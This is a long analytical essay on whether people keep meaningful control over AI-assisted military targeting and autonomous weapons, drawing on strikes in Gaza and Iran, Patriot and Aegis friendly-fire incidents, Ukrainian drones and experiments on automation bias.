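Abraham's interviews are good evidence that some Israeli officers approved names without examining them, which is enough to refute the claim that analysts verified every target. The video and images from Minab show which kind of missile hit the school and how long the building had looked like a school. But this evidence does not show how often reviewers in either war caught bad target proposals.

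The public cases are also an unusual sample. If a reviewer removes a school from a target list, journalists are unlikely to hear about it because nobody is killed there. The failures that become public may be typical of the process or rare exceptions. Official success stories are no more representative, because armed forces choose which ones to publicize.

Outsiders usually don't know which strikes involved AI. It was only in 2026 that The Independent and the monitoring group Airwars identified Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi as the first known civilian to die in a US airstrike that the military acknowledged AI had assisted. Without a list of AI-assisted strikes, outsiders can't compare their error rate with that of other strikes. Suppliers may not know either. According to Amnesty International USA, the head of Anthropic told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the US had used his company's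 software to select targets in Iran.

To settle most of the argument about control, investigators would need to know, for each target, when a reviewer opened the file, which images and documents the reviewer looked at, how old these were, what the software had recommended, and whether the reviewer changed anything. They would also need the proposals that people rejected. Modern software can record all this automatically, and both militaries may already have much of it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a human or a machine makes the decision matters less than whether anyone checks the answer afterwards. He said that armed forces that don't assess the effects of their AI-assisted strikes cannot know whether their tools are making things better or worse.

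### The September hearing

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The host appears to have been the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan group of House members that can hold hearings but cannot pass bills. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses, including Feldstein, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA and Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston. Abraham's article on Lavender went into the record.

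Feldstein told O'Connor that mistakes are inevitable because operators have very little time to review the intelligence on a target. Machines now do so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations that one design flaw can also affect a great many strikes. The fifth witness, Anna Mysyshyn, directs the Institute for Innovative Governance.

Retired commanders who spoke to Schogol in June saw it differently. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled that a lot of information went unused because he had too few analysts to process it. He thinks AI helps people consider evidence they would otherwise never have seen. David Deptula, who planned much of the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, said the critical distinction was between "AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the kill chain". In his view, what matters is whether commanders and operators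 retain appropriate human judgement. Ross Coffman, a retired Army general, said that the US military was not replacing humans with AI but that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were aiming to.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a critic of current policy, calls Maven's original task of finding objects in drone footage the clearest example of an autonomous function that reduced analysts' errors in a supporting role. The group also warns that human oversight gets worse with the speed and volume that make such tools attractive.

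Deptula and the witnesses disagree more about whether armed forces meet the standard than about the standard itself. People controlled the kill chain in both wars in the sense that they had formal authority, including the officers who spent 20 seconds on a name. But that authority is little evidence of control if control means that someone could have recognised a bad target and stopped the strike. Votel's point is strong where software brings up evidence and someone has time to read it, but it doesn't apply where software brings up more targets and nobody reads more about each one.

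More accurate targeting would not necessarily mean fewer mistakes. Albergotti says that automation also increases the possible number of strikes. If an air force cuts its error rate from 2 percent to 1 percent but goes from 100 strikes a day to 1,000, it will make ten mistaken strikes a day instead of two. He also compares military AI to self-driving cars, which crash less often than human drivers but attract more outrage when they do.

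### A five-second minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Operational commanders could waive the requirement, and defensive systems that have to react at once would be exempt. The group argues that without a few seconds to process what they see, operators can only approve. The minimum would also make semi-autonomous operation the default and full autonomy an exception for particular missions.

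The proposal has an advantage over the flexible standard in Directive 3000.09 because anyone can measure five seconds. Five seconds may be enough to tell whether a drone is closing in on a tank or a tractor.

The five-second requirement would have changed nothing in either of these wars. The Israeli officers reportedly had 20 seconds and still called themselves a rubber stamp, and at Minab people had years to check the target. The rule would also apply to autonomous weapons, not to software that proposes targets for people to attack by other means. Five seconds is about right for recognising an object on a screen, but a reviewer needs other sources and the time to consult them to learn who lives in a house, or what a building has become since someone last labelled it.

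The group's second proposal applies more directly to targeting software. It would require suppliers to show, before winning a contract, that their systems meet standards for robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. Suppliers would also have to document the known ways their systems fail. A buyer could use this rule to insist that targeting software display the age of its data.

In July 2026, Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced a bipartisan bill that would prohibit AI-enabled weapons from carrying out intentionally lethal strikes without meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). The people who approved names in Gaza would probably have counted as human decision-makers in the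 loop.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) goes much further and calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states have adopted safeguards, including limits that keep the speed and scale of operations within people's cognitive capacities. The moratorium would have ruled out Lavender as the officers described it. It might not have saved the school in Minab if an analyst had entered the fatal label years earlier and no AI system had processed it.

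For a fixed site like the school, the most useful safeguard may be an automatic check. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. The software would do a check that analysts were supposed to do, and would leave the decision to them. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

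## Weapons that complete an attack: air defence and drones in Ukraine

Targeting software leaves the attack itself to people, but air-defence systems and some drones can carry out the last steps on their own. This makes it easier to see what an operator no longer does, though it can be harder to tell who decided to attack, because people may have set the weapon's rules days or years earlier.

### What an air-defence crew does

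An air-defence system uses radar to find objects in the sky, a computer to work out which are threats, and a gun or missiles to shoot them down. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 such systems, which at least 60 states have operated. Most can run in a manual mode, with an operator in the loop, or in an automatic mode, with the operator on the loop.

The US Army's Patriot can shoot down both aircraft and ballistic missiles. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes what its crews do. In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies objects and helps with the engagement, but it cannot fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator intervenes, and Hawley says the crew has few chances to do so. The crew can still abort a missile in flight.

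Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly and misidentification is more likely. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because a person could not keep up with each step of intercepting a ballistic missile.

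On American warships with the Aegis system, the crew does much of its work before any threat appears. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) explains that operators write "doctrine statements", if-then rules for classifying what the radar sees. A rule might treat an object as hostile if it is flying low and fast towards the ship and does not respond to a signal that friendly aircraft answer. Aegis can then choose a weapon and fire on its own, but in practice the Navy requires a person's permission, and a keyed switch can disable the missile launchers. The Aegis operators interviewed by Montgomery, a Navy commander, regarded the decision to use lethal force as the captain's. They also did not fully trust the system, partly because they did not understand how all the rules interacted.

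Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects ships and bases from missiles and shells that have got past other defences. In automatic mode it can find, track and shoot at them while the crew watches and can stop it. A British minister told Parliament in 2014 that a person must authorise Phalanx to fire. This could mean approving each burst or merely enabling automatic fire. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch campaign group PAX, notes that such systems have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than other autonomous weapons. One reason is that wrongly firing a gun at a shell usually wastes only ammunition, while wrongly hitting an aircraft with a missile can kill its crew.

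### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft within about ten days. The first was a British Tornado, whose two crew members died. Patriot's computer had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, got no reply and launched. They had about a minute to decide, and a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the call.

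A British inquiry, summarised by Bode and Watts, found several causes. The computer's criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles worldwide, rather than those Iraq was likely to use. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft also had problems, and the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone readied them. On 2 April, radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the crews' screens. According to Hawley, an officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy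 F-18 instead and killed its pilot.

The two cases show different failures of control. The crew that fired on the Tornado had the authority and a little time to hold fire, but they lacked the information that would have given them a reason to. In the F-18 case, the officer gave an order without realising that it would start an attack. That is worse than nominal approval, because the officer did not intend to approve an attack.

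Investigators disagreed about how much to blame the operators. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer in the F-18 case for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. He blamed the Army for cutting crews' experience and training after 1991, just when automation had made their job harder. He had warned of such problems in a 1992 paper. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, the general in charge of Army air defence worried about his crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". In an email to Hawley's laboratory, he described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

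The two shootings made up 18 percent of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, a rate that Hawley called unacceptable in an earlier report. But when almost everything in the sky is friendly, even rare errors can make up a large share of the shots. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in the first 30 days, when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two shootings amount to about one per 20,000 sorties, though many of those flights were probably never near a Patriot. The board said that trusting the software would suit a heavy missile attack, and it recommended more operator control for other conditions.

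Restoring human control also had a drawback. After the second shooting, the US Air Force required Patriot units to get its permission for every launch, even in self-defence. Fortunately, no more ballistic missiles came, but Hawley says the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, since there is often no time to ask for permission when one is coming.

### The Vincennes and the Gettysburg

People can also make fatal mistakes when the machine's data is correct. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and a year earlier an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on another American ship, whose captain had held fire. The Vincennes's crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and told the captain it was descending. The ship's Aegis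 records later showed the airliner had been climbing and sending a civilian identification code.

Montgomery concludes that the passengers might have lived if the crew had relied on the machine. That is probably right about the altitude and the code, but Aegis could not determine the type of aircraft. The system may also have contributed to the confusion. Bode and Watts report that Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number without the captain's knowledge, and that its old number went to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen an aircraft descending.

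The frigate USS Sides was nearby and had access to the same tracking data. It had no Aegis system of its own, but its captain judged that the aircraft was not behaving like a threat. Better automation does not explain why the two ships judged the aircraft differently, and neither does having a person who could refuse to fire, because both ships had one.

The problem occurred again in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also has Aegis, fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. It shot down one, whose two crew members ejected safely, and narrowly missed the other. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the Navy's investigation found repeated faults in the data link and in the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft. The Gettysburg's crew believed that both were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. For almost five minutes after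 the first report of the shooting, the strike group's watch officer did not order a ceasefire.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training, poor cohesion and the failure of others on the cruiser to challenge the mistake forcefully. More automation might have helped if it had warned the crew that their data was unreliable. But a fully automatic system using the same faulty data could also have fired.

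On 1 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported four days later that most observers suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot, while anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. Until we know which weapon fired, it is too early to blame automation.

### Has human control become hollow?

Bode and Watts argue that air-defence systems have made human control "meaningless" in two senses. Human control often has little effect, because the systems are too fast and complex for operators to think through a decision. It has also become less meaningful over time, as each upgrade gave the machine more tasks and left people to monitor it. Bode and Watts worry that decades of this practice have led armed forces to accept a very small role for people, and that the same standard could spread to other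 autonomous weapons.

They argue that for control to be meaningful, operators must understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice. These conditions are close to the test of time, information and authority, but put more emphasis on knowing the machine's weaknesses. The crew that shot down the Tornado could not meet the first condition because the Army knew the classification software was unreliable and did not tell its operators.

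Bode and Watts also cite the speed of several short-range systems, which reportedly need only about six seconds from detecting a target to firing at it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because it measures how fast the machine can act, not how much time a person has. The captain of the Vincennes had about three minutes and 40 seconds, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute. Both needed better information at least as much as more time. An Iranian crew had only about ten seconds before it shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in January 2020, killing 176 people. By Iran's account, the operator tried to ask for permission but could not get through. Even there, a picture of civilian air traffic might have prevented the mistake.

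The main reply is that no better arrangement is possible against incoming missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* points out that involving a person causes delay and makes a successful interception less likely. Montgomery imagines an American destroyer in the South China Sea waiting for human permission when supersonic missiles arrive. Its crew has less than five seconds, and the ship is hit. At three times the speed of sound, a missile covers about a kilometre a second, so one that appears 25 kilometres away arrives in about 25 seconds. If the defence needs six of those seconds, people have 19 left to notice the missile, understand the situation and decide. If ten missiles arrive together, they have less than two seconds for each.

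Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts that defending against mass missile attacks requires a high degree of automation, because operators who intervene too much could be overwhelmed. He wants crews to learn through experience when to trust the machine, but he doubts that people can stay alert for hours and then step in at the right moment. He concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

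The reply is convincing for missiles but much less so for aircraft, which usually leave more time to decide and may be full of passengers. Letting the machine handle missiles and requiring people to approve shots at aircraft would not be enough on its own, because the machine can mistake one for the other, as Patriot did when it misclassified the F-18 as a missile. The crew also needs a way to find out when the machine's classification is wrong.

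How much control people keep is also partly a choice, not just a result of physics. Montgomery notes that Patriot and Aegis do very similar work, yet the Army let junior crews run Patriot in automatic mode while the Navy kept the decision with a ship's captain.

### How a drone finishes its attack

In Ukraine, the argument is about offensive weapons, and the operators being replaced are drone pilots. CSIS reports that drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Most of these drones depend on people throughout the mission. Hitting one target with a first-person-view drone takes three to six people, including a pilot for each drone, someone who monitors the sensors and watches for jamming, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack.

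The weakest point is the radio link, which jammers or terrain can cut as the drone descends. Terminal guidance gets around this in four steps:

1. The pilot flies towards the target area and finds a target on the video.
2. The pilot marks it on the screen, and software on board records what it looks like.
3. The software finds the same object in each new video frame and steers towards it.
4. If the link fails, the drone continues to the marked target by itself.

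Used this way, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon under US policy, because a person has selected the individual target and the software takes over only the last part of the pilot's flying. Once the link has failed, nobody can change the target. The software can also lose the target behind smoke or start following a similar object nearby.

*Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) reports that by early 2025 Ukraine had begun using Bumblebee drones, which can finish an attack autonomously. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt funded them. They had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by that spring and have flown thousands more since. But Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones every month. Even 10,000 Bumblebee flights a year would be less than half a percent of the total at 200,000 drones a month. Other drones have similar software, so the overall share must be higher, but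 a reliable count is hard to find. CSIS says only that software for recognising targets and helping with navigation is already routine in Ukraine.

### Hit rates and the demand for pilots

Supporters of terminal guidance often claim that it raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. An improvement is plausible, since the software works at the moment when a pilot is most likely to lose control, but its size is hard to judge without knowing which drones the figures include. If half of all drones crash or lose their signal before the pilot can mark a target, and 75 percent of the rest hit, then only 37.5 percent of all drones hit. The best units may also get the new drones first, in which case some of the difference would come from better pilots.

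Ruzic reports that Russia claimed a similar figure for the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, with a hit rate of 77.7 percent by mid-2024. This does not confirm the earlier claim, because the Lancet is a different and much more expensive weapon, and Russia has an obvious interest in making it look effective. A hit also does not necessarily destroy the target.

If the claim about terminal guidance is roughly right, the same crews could hit about five times as many targets, even if every drone still had its own pilot. A unit needs nearly seven drones for each hit on average at a hit rate of 15 percent, but fewer than one and a half at 75 percent.

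Terminal guidance does much less to help one pilot fly several drones at once. If the software steers for the last 20 seconds of a 15-minute flight, it takes over about 2 percent of the pilot's flying time. The pilot still has to fly the drone to the area and find a target. To direct ten drones, a pilot would need software that could also navigate and search. In *Chasing True AI Autonomy*, Goncharuk (2025) argues that such systems would let one person supervise several drones. He runs a company that develops them, and he presents this as a prospect rather than a measured result. Steckler found that every uncrewed system in the war still needed at least one pilot, which suggests that one person was not supervising several drones on any scale by early 2026.

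The effect on training is also uncertain. Software that handles the final dive would remove one of the hardest skills, which could shorten the roughly three months a beginner now needs. But pilots would still have to learn to navigate, avoid jamming and tell a real vehicle from a decoy. They would also need to learn when the software is likely to lose its target, much as Patriot crews needed to know when not to trust theirs.

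### Russia's V2U and the question of full autonomy

Russia's V2U drone may choose its own targets, which would go much further than terminal guidance. In mid-2026, CSIS called it "fully autonomous" and said Russia had come closest to a drone that can do everything alone. But CSIS also wrote that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a machine that completes a whole mission using only what is on board. Later in the same paper, it warned that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

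These statements are difficult to reconcile, but they may be based on different standards. CSIS considers a machine genuinely autonomous if a person gives it a goal and it then plans a route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies a target, and decides how to strike it. The V2U might do some of these things but not all. The warning also appears in a passage urging the United States to experiment faster, and a less careful description would support that argument.

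CSIS does not explain how the V2U chooses a target, how often it does so without a person, or how often it is wrong. Wreckage could show whether a drone has the hardware and software to recognise vehicles, but it might not show whether someone had selected a particular vehicle before launch. The same uncertainty surrounds the Kargu-2 in Libya. The V2U is evidence that Russia is trying to remove the pilot, but weak evidence of how far it has succeeded.

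Later reporting has not clearly overturned the judgement that nobody has fielded full autonomy. In August 2026, Ruzic wrote that Russian target-selection software operates without meaningful human review. But in a January 2026 Lancet strike he describes, a reconnaissance drone first found a Ukrainian anti-aircraft gun and passed on its coordinates. That reconnaissance system now includes software that can detect and identify targets automatically, so machines may have done much of the detection and identification, but a person may still have decided to attack.

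Even if CSIS is right, its conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because the US definition of an autonomous weapon does not require the weapon to plan its own mission. By that standard, weapons such as Israel's Harpy have arguably been autonomous for decades, although there may not yet be a drone that can carry out a complete mission against varied targets.

### What passed to the machines

The table shows how far each weapon has taken over, assuming that it works as described.

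| Weapon and mode | What the machine does | What people decide | Last chance to change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic | Finds, tracks and shoots at incoming objects | When to switch it on and within what limits | The seconds before or during firing |
| Patriot, automatic | Classifies objects and launches missiles | When to use the mode; whether to intervene | Aborting the missile in flight |
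| Aegis, normal US practice | Classifies objects and prepares an attack | Whether to fire | Usually before launch |
| Drone with terminal guidance | Steers the last part of the flight | Which target to hit | When the link fails |
| V2U, if fully autonomous | Flies, searches, selects a target and attacks | Whether and where to launch it | Probably before launch |

Machines have clearly replaced operators in firing the weapon in the first two cases and in guiding the final approach in the fourth. Against incoming missiles, they often do work that no person could do in time. In the air-defence cases, a commander still decides when to use automatic mode, but some of the judgement about individual targets has moved to people who are not present. Before the Tornado's crew took off, engineers and staff had defined an anti-radiation missile too broadly, which contributed to the aircraft being shot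 down. More time would have helped the lieutenant only if he could have used it to discover their mistake.

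## Experiments on how people use machine advice

Investigators of real strikes hear mainly about the machine errors that people missed, so they cannot tell how many errors people caught. Experimenters can plant errors and count both the ones participants catch and the ones they miss. Most have tested civilians or students at a desk, with no lives at stake.

People can misuse a machine's advice in two ways. Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead a person to act on bad advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because no alarm sounded (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own view despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. A fair test has to measure both, because someone who ignores every recommendation would appear to do well on a test that only counted how often people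 followed bad advice.

### Friend or foe in ten seconds

Two linked experiments used the same military task. In the first, Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and parts of the aircraft were hidden. In most rounds, a "team member" then offered advice, and participants could change their answer.

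The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained, and whether the advice was right or wrong. That made eight combinations, and a ninth condition offered no advice.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. But they counted all changes, including those from wrong to right, so these figures measure how much people relied on AI, not how often it misled them.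 The estimate for people with the most background is also uncertain because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

For the second experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 took part for a very small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

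The main results cover only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching to AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

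The estimates in the third row adjust for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. After these adjustments, the cadets' odds of accepting bad advice were about 61 percent lower than the public's.

The cadets also seemed to weigh the advice. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a person or an AI. The matched public group barely responded to either factor. Taking testing into account was sensible, but it could not help the cadets here because the advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of the label. In a real headquarters, doing so would help only if the claims about testing were true.

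The cadets' advantage may partly reflect skill at the task. The public scored 52 percent in practice, barely better than guessing between two possible answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this difference, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were all at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many more people.

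Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, but their figures probably don't support this. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and since the advice was right about half the time, it should have been right in about 258. They kept their first answer in 229 of those, or 89 percent. This count probably includes rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, since it is hard to believe that the cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct suggestions. If they were right the first time as often as in practice, that would account for about 199 of the 229, leaving 30 real refusals. The true number of refusals could be higher, because the practice rounds had no time limit. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first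 answer.

The experiment is still useful evidence that future officers do not automatically defer to a machine. The participants had less time than the 20 seconds that Israeli officers reportedly spent on each name in Gaza, but everything they needed was on the screen. They also faced no danger, and cadets who rejected the advice did not have to justify their decision to a superior who wanted the target approved.

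### When people make the machine worse

A person who reviews a machine's output can repair its errors, but can also spoil its correct answers:

*accuracy of the pair* = *accuracy of the machine* + *errors repaired* − *correct answers spoiled*

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people given the same kind of AI advice did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another. When looking for fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, and the two together were right 69 percent of the time. So for every 100 reviews, people replaced correct AI answers with wrong ones four more times than they corrected the AI's errors. When identifying birds, the AI again scored 73 percent, but people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with its help. They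 must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 pictures.

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 such results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. If the typical spread is 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means a gap of 2.3 points.

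On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). The second result depended mainly on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI did, the combination performed worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust a machine.

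The type of task also mattered. Human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone when choosing from fixed options (*g* = −0.27), but somewhat better when creating something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). That gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Approving or rejecting a proposed target is a choice between fixed options, while drafting a plan is closer to a creative task. If the pattern carries over to war, combining people with AI is more likely to work well for planning than for approving targets.

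Newer models have not removed the problem. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, which produces text and images. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, because most experimenters did not test the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each automated stage, though a second AI agent from a different model family mostly agreed with the first. They included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many experiments probably used models that are no longer among the best.

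The 2026 results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task than when both worked on all of it. Only three experiments in the 2024 data had assigned the parts in advance. The 2026 finding is encouraging for the original idea of human-machine teaming, which was to let each side do what it does best. Having a reviewer repeat the machine's whole analysis with less time and data is less promising. The researchers caution that experiments with a division of labour may have differed in other ways too.

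These results do not prove that armed forces should remove the reviewer. They varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to what would happen in any particular headquarters. Experimenters also need a correct answer to score against, so they can test whether people recognise a tank in a photograph, but not whether people are right about how many civilian deaths destroying it would justify.

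Even experts can follow bad advice from a machine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of research on AI at work, describes a test in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent. More experienced radiologists were affected less, but their accuracy still fell. The review also covers an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read applications less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

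### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has tested AI with serving personnel in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Most participants are air battle managers, who direct aircraft and match them to tasks. In each two-week event, software teams work beside the battle managers and write tools for them. In the first trial, in April 2025, the battle managers fought a simulated battle with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software, according to ExecutiveGov.

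Six companies and a team of military programmers took part in each of the next three trials. The table gives the results that officials and participants reported.

| Trial | Task | With AI | People without the new tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose weapons for identified targets | Under 10 seconds; up to 30 times as many options; error rate similar to people's | About 16 minutes in one account, 10 in another |
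| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft courses of action | Under a minute; 97% of the best tool's options viable | About 19 minutes; 48% of options viable |
| MASH, May 2026 | Both of these, plus deciding what could be done about a target | Five or six tasks in about an hour | One task in 50 to 60 minutes |

The tools were clearly faster than people, but how much faster is uncertain. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, told reporters that the machines in DASH 2 were 16 times as fast as people and produced 30 times as many solutions (DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*). Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the same team, recalled that the machines took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while people took 16 minutes to produce three (The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting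 Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). That would make the machines about 120 times as fast. The two officers may have been describing different tools or stages of the trial.

Claude was also less impressed by the quality of the options, which he said "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of software that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. He expected that, for the foreseeable future, a person would need to check the plans. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* calls the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". It adds that one change to an algorithm would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to over 90 percent.

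Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to review the options for one problem. The software ranked the solutions, so people mostly chose from the top of the list. The ranking therefore matters a great deal, and a battle manager can correct it only by knowing what a better option would look like.

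DASH 3 produced the most striking result, but it compared the best of several tools with typical human performance. The Air Force, which judged the plans, has not published the average for all the tools. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the winning company had spent time putting the briefing material into a form its software could read. People and machines received the same 20 or so pages, but the people had to remember them under pressure. Many also had to plan for ships, satellites or electronic warfare, in which they had little training. The comparison is fair if planners will face the same conditions in war, but it does not show how well experienced staff would plan for familiar problems.

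The 97 percent also measures the machine's proposals alone, and there is no figure for the share of plans that were viable after a person had reviewed them. The best tool alone did far better than people alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that in such cases people tended to make the result worse. Reviewers might still help if they looked only for problems the software could not detect. Weather might be one, since the simulation did not fully include it and people had to add its effects by hand.

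The operators described the tools as support. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that the AI gave the team a starting point to build on. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that trust in the AI rose steadily during the trial. Rising trust is an improvement only if the software is reliable, and the published results don't show whether operators became better at spotting wrong plans.

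Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the DASH 3 tools was ready for operational use or could replace human planners by itself. Drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. Breaking Defense adds that developers could also write software for the other 12, so the trial, which tested automation of one step, does not show how much of planning the Air Force will eventually automate.

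The May 2026 trial, MASH, joined tools from different companies into one process. Captain Adam Sochia said that a task that had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier now took so little time that they could do five or six. By then the team had also practised for a week, and the developers had changed the software in response to the team's comments. The organisers could separate these effects by having half the crews use the tools first and then work without them.

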